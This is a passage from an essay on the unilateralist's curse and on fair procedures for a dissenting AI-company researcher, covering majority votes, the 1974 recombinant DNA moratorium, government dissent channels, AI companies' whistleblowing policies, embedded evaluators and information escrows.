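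The unilateralist's curse is also at its worst here, because so many people could act. If 10,000 people feared an AI catastrophe and each had a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would reach that conclusion, the same as for Lewis's 100 scientists. The only safe policy is for all of them to rule out violence in advance, however convincing the argument for an exception seems.

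## What procedures could make a dissenter's act legitimate?

An act or decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it even when they think it is a mistake. A researcher who leaks a file or blocks a door imposes one person's judgment on people who reject it. Those people might have reason to accept the act if the researcher had followed a fair procedure first.

### Better decisions and acceptable decisions

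A procedure can make a decision more likely to be right, and it can give the losing side a reason to accept the decision. Many procedures do only one of these. People often accept a coin toss because it favours nobody, but it would give the team of nine the right outcome only half the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote. A panel of experts picked by the company's chief executive might be right more often than the nine, but the dissenter could still object to how the chief executive picked it.

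Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately odd example of a rule that the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. If everyone obeyed it, the unilateralist's curse would disappear, because tall people are no more optimistic than short ones. But the rule wouldn't prevent the tallest person's mistakes, and few people would agree to it.

People can also feel fairly treated when their objections have no effect. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a target for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenters fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change the target thought it fairer than those who could not comment did. A company could therefore calm its dissenters by collecting their objections and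 ignoring them, so staff feeling heard is weak evidence that a channel works.

### Following institutions, voting and imagining a vote

A dissenter who follows the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" could keep testing the result and arguing that disclosure would do good, but would not send the file after losing a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three rules for deciding when to give way like this.

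One procedure is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the unilateralist's curse would disappear once everyone did so. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have reduced the risk that one careless editor would decide for everybody. Deferring fails if the institution is biased. It also fails if each country defers only to its own law, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

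Another rule is to promote a majority vote among the people able to act, accept the result, and encourage others to accept it. The third rule, for when people can't communicate, is to act only if you judge that a majority would vote for the act.

An imagined vote protects the team only if its members know something about each other's views. Suppose each of the nine has judged the file without hearing from the others. Someone who favours disclosure has a credence of 0.7 and should expect each colleague to agree with a probability of 0.58, which gives a 72% chance that at least five of the nine favour it. Everyone who favours disclosure would therefore imagine winning the vote and send the file, and harmful disclosures would again happen 96% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help somewhat even when predictions are inaccurate, provided that the most optimistic people realise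 they are unusually optimistic, as a dissenter who has heard eight objections does.

### Who should vote?

One advantage of a vote among those able to act is that they are often easy to identify. But the result may be skewed, because people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. For example, a colleague who believed a file should stay inside the company might have refused to keep a copy, and would therefore have no vote.

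The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the act would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could carry out an act. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect think it would do harm. A two-to-one vote seems a poor reason to go ahead. They also consider excluding some people who can act. If four of five countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the climate, and the fifth wants to vote but will proceed whatever the result, it is doubtful whether the fifth should have a vote.

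Bostrom and colleagues leave the dispute open, but it is easier to settle if the group splits it into two questions. People who understand the test should judge whether the result is genuine, since competence matters most there. Whether the risk is worth running is partly for those who bear it to decide. The public can't vote on a confidential file, but a regulator or an elected official, unlike eight employees of the company, has the authority to read it on the public's behalf.

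### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes. Berg was not convinced they were right, but he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that work could resume under guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and temporarily ruled out the most dangerous ones.

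Bostrom and colleagues use the 1974 pause to show that a group can create a procedure where none exists. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that the pause had a natural end, and that scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated lost only some time. The feared accidents did not happen, and the US government later relaxed its rules. This doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody could have known in 1974 how things would turn out.

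The meeting did less to give outsiders a reason to accept its conclusions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to examine them. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended in early 1977 that the research continue with some extra safeguards. Its conclusion was nearly the same as that of the experts at the meeting, but its members were among the people who would live next to the laboratories.

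### Official channels for dissent

Some government agencies have permanent procedures for employees who think a decision is wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its procedure for differing professional opinions around 1980. An employee who has tried informal discussion submits a written explanation of the disagreement. A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one the employee proposed. The panel reports to the manager, who decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official. The NRC forbids retaliation, though some employees said in a 2018 internal study that they had suffered for dissenting.

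Only a handful of employees use the procedure in a typical year. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used it in July 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down. He thought new information about nearby faults meant it should stay closed until its owner proved it could withstand earthquakes on them. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, after someone had leaked his confidential dissent to the Associated Press.

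An earlier dissent had more effect, but only after about ten years. From the early 1990s, the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld warned that cracked tubes in steam generators could fail during an accident. In 2001, a committee of the agency's independent advisers concluded that several of the issues he had raised needed more work, and the NRC added them to its research plans.

The State Department's Dissent Channel dates from 1971, during the Vietnam War. It lets diplomats send messages on foreign policy to the Policy Planning Staff, who pass them to the secretary of state and other leaders and write the replies. Diplomats usually send only a few messages a year, and few are known to have reversed a policy. The department's rules forbid retaliation, but they can't stop a president's staff from making threats. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers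 from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

In July 2021, 23 officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Taliban were advancing fast and to urge a quicker evacuation. The city fell 33 days later. Under the department's rules, a full reply normally takes 30 to 60 working days, so it would have come too late. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and that the department was already doing some of what it recommended.

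| Channel | Who decides | Time for an answer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | A senior manager, advised by a panel with one member the employee proposed | 14 months in Peck's case, including the appeal | Yes |
| State Department Dissent Channel | The department's leaders | Normally 30 to 60 working days | No |
| OpenAI's process for AI safety concerns | Compliance staff, who can pass the concern to executives or a board committee | No limit stated | None described |

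Both government channels put the disagreement on record and require someone to reply with reasons. The NRC's is closer to a fair hearing because the dissenter helps choose who judges the case. Neither channel is suited to a danger that may arrive within weeks.

### Reporting policies at AI companies

The last row of the table comes from the *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) published in January. Employees can raise a safety concern in ordinary discussions, with the Compliance team, or anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance staff then consult specialists and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

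This review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is explicitly not a formal investigation. It would help the dissenter on the team of nine if executives had never seen the test result. If they had seen and understood it, the reviewers could find that the process had worked without asking whether the decision was correct. OpenAI asks employees in that position to consider whether the decision involved good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate, and adds that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. This is a fair statement of what legitimacy requires, but the company is describing its own decisions.

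Under OpenAI's policy, an employee who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. The section on safety concerns sets no such deadlines. Employees can report to outside authorities at any time without telling the company, but OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. Sending the team's file to an evaluator without permission would probably count too.

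AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published. It also says the policy lacks a way to appeal, details of how independent the Compliance team is from lawyers and executives, and figures on how the reporting channel performs. The policy doesn't mention the monthly updates to whistleblowers that California's SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

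Anthropic has published a narrower policy. According to AIWI, it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for managing dangerous models), while unpublished policies cover other wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks those rules are too weak would have no breach to report. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by January 2026.

Private policies may still contain useful protections. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of eight companies full marks for an anonymous channel that lets investigators reply to the person reporting. Only two companies had a channel run by an outside provider, and four scored zero on having a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

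A promise not to retaliate is also hard to enforce. AIWI points out that most American technology workers can be dismissed at will under their contracts, and that company policies usually give them no legal rights. It cites research in which people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure partly reflects how many people report internally first, so it doesn't by itself prove that reporting externally is safer.

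Staff also need to know the rules in advance, because even a careful employee can't follow a procedure if the company decides what it permits only after they have acted. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and colleagues, they asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### Evaluators inside the company

A dissenter could take a concern to outside evaluators, who might be better informed than hotline staff. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They might find a worrying test result without anyone sending it to them.

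OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the arrangements the company announced on 16 November are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

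These evaluators can't serve as a confidential channel for dissent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

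Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include one valuable protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. METR had a similar right in its November review of Anthropic's risk report. Readers can then tell that something is missing and trust the result less, whereas a company with a silent veto can suppress a bad review.

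Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

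An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from who chose the auditor. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. Even so, a regulator or an independent fund that assigned evaluators to AI companies would answer much of Gyges's objection.

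### Reports that wait for a match

Ayres and Unkovic's *Information Escrows* (2012) describes another way to protect dissenters. Someone deposits a report with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if others deposit matching reports, so nobody has to be the first to speak. The nonprofit Callisto uses this idea to support survivors of sexual assault, putting them in touch with help when two of them name the same person. Psst, which supports whistleblowers in technology, offers a digital safe for information and looks for connections between deposits. OpenAI's policy has no such arrangement.

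In an escrow, everyone who favours disclosure would deposit the file with the intermediary, who would send it to the evaluator once enough people had done so. How well this would work for the team depends on how many matching deposits the escrow requires.

| Deposits needed | Harmful disclosures that happen | Good disclosures that don't happen | Right outcome overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Almost none | 60% |
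| 3 | 54% | Less than 1% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 3% | 85% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 90% |

If the escrow opens only after five deposits, it works as a secret majority vote, and a losing minority never has to reveal itself. If it opens after two, it gives little protection against a shared misjudgment. Two matching reports are much more convincing in assault cases, because each survivor reports a separate event, while two researchers who deposit the same file have only interpreted it in the same way. An escrow for safety concerns should therefore require more matches, or count only people who examined different evidence. Fear of exposure would also deter some people from making deposits, so a company or nonprofit that ran an escrow would first have to earn its staff's trust.

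### If the accused controls the channel

A company can choose who hears complaints about it and can delay the process until the model is released. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier system because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI's 2026 policy gives Compliance staff the main role in handling reports instead, but they also work for the company.

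A dissenter whose request is rejected may be tempted to conclude that the channel was rigged. Suppose an honest channel accepts 80% of justified requests to disclose and 20% of unjustified ones, while a rigged channel rejects every request. The researcher who suspects a shared source starts with a credence of 36.5%, and the company then rejects the request.

| Chance, before the answer, that the channel is rigged | The researcher's credence after a rejection |
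|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

A rejection is only weak evidence that the channel is rigged, because honest channels also turn down many requests. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of rigging should raise that to 16% after a rejection. Even if the channel were certainly rigged, the researcher should be no more confident in their own judgment than before.

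Losing is therefore different from a failure of the channel. Peck lost after a panel heard his case and a senior official considered his appeal, which gave him some reason to accept the outcome. A channel has failed if nobody independent of the disputed decision will hear the case, if the deadline passes without a reasoned answer, or if managers punish the dissenter or hide evidence. It has also failed if the harm will occur before an answer comes. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law may also protect someone who goes public because they reasonably believe evidence might be concealed or destroyed.

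When one body fails to act on a report, the researcher may take it to the next one that could check the facts, but isn't justified in skipping all the remaining checks. If the company ignores the report, the board or the state attorney general may still examine it. Going to the press becomes reasonable when those bodies have also failed or plainly can't act in time.

### A procedure for the team of nine

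Suppose the company plans to release the model in three weeks. The dissenter could use the time as follows.

| Day | Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the claim and what would refute it | Indirect, from medical trials |
| 2 | Collect colleagues' estimates separately, then discuss them | Good, from laboratory experiments |
| 3 to 7 | Consult an outsider with different incentives | Some, from pollution audits |
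| 7 | Ask the company for a decision by day 14 | Indirect, from software security |
| 14 | Take the least irreversible step that could still work | Argument only |

On the first day, the researcher writes down their judgment that the result is genuine and that an evaluator could act on it before the release. They also write down what would change their mind, such as the worrying behaviour disappearing in at least 18 of 20 reruns after engineers fix the suspected fault. Without this record, they could easily explain away whatever the reruns show. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Treatments and trials also changed in other ways, but the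 drop probably came partly from researchers no longer being able to choose their main outcome late.

On the second day, each colleague privately writes down how likely it is that the result is genuine, that the evaluator would help and that the file would help an attacker. If they spoke in turn, the first two could decide the outcome. After hearing both oppose disclosure, a third colleague who privately favours it should conclude that it would probably do harm and will say so, as will everyone who speaks later. When disclosure would do good, the first two speakers would both oppose it 9% of the time, and all eight colleagues would then end up against it. If they judged separately, all eight would be wrong in about one in 15,000 such cases. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports that such chains of agreement formed in 41 of the 56 experimental rounds in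 which the early speakers' choices made them possible.

The outsider should not own shares in the company or stand to gain from a scandal, and should see the eight objections as well as the researcher's case. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Such an expert can say whether the suspected kind of fault often produces such results, but not whether this particular file is convincing.

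On day 7, the researcher asks the company, and the board's safety committee if there is one, for written permission to show the evaluator the file. The request sets a deadline of day 14, which leaves a week to delay the release. Deadlines have worked on software companies slow to repair flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that a company became nearly two and a half times as likely to issue a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public. A software flaw is easier to demonstrate than a danger from a model, so the researcher should expect a deadline to have less effect.

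If the company agrees, the researcher can show the evaluator the file. If it refuses and gives good reasons, the researcher should become less confident in their judgment and will usually have reason to stop. If the channel fails and the researcher is still confident enough to act given the stakes, the least irreversible adequate step is probably a confidential report to the state attorney general that omits details an attacker could use. The next is a public resignation that reveals no secrets. Another memo to the same manager would be easy to take back but inadequate, because nobody would act on it in time.

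The eight colleagues' vote counts more against some of these steps than others. It is a strong reason not to send the file to an evaluator without permission, under the second of Bostrom and colleagues' rules. But where the law gives each employee a right to report a danger to the authorities, the colleagues can't take that right away by voting. Lawmakers gave it to individuals partly because a whole team can be wrong. The vote and the colleagues' reasons still belong in the report, so that the official who reads it can judge how much weight the vote deserves.
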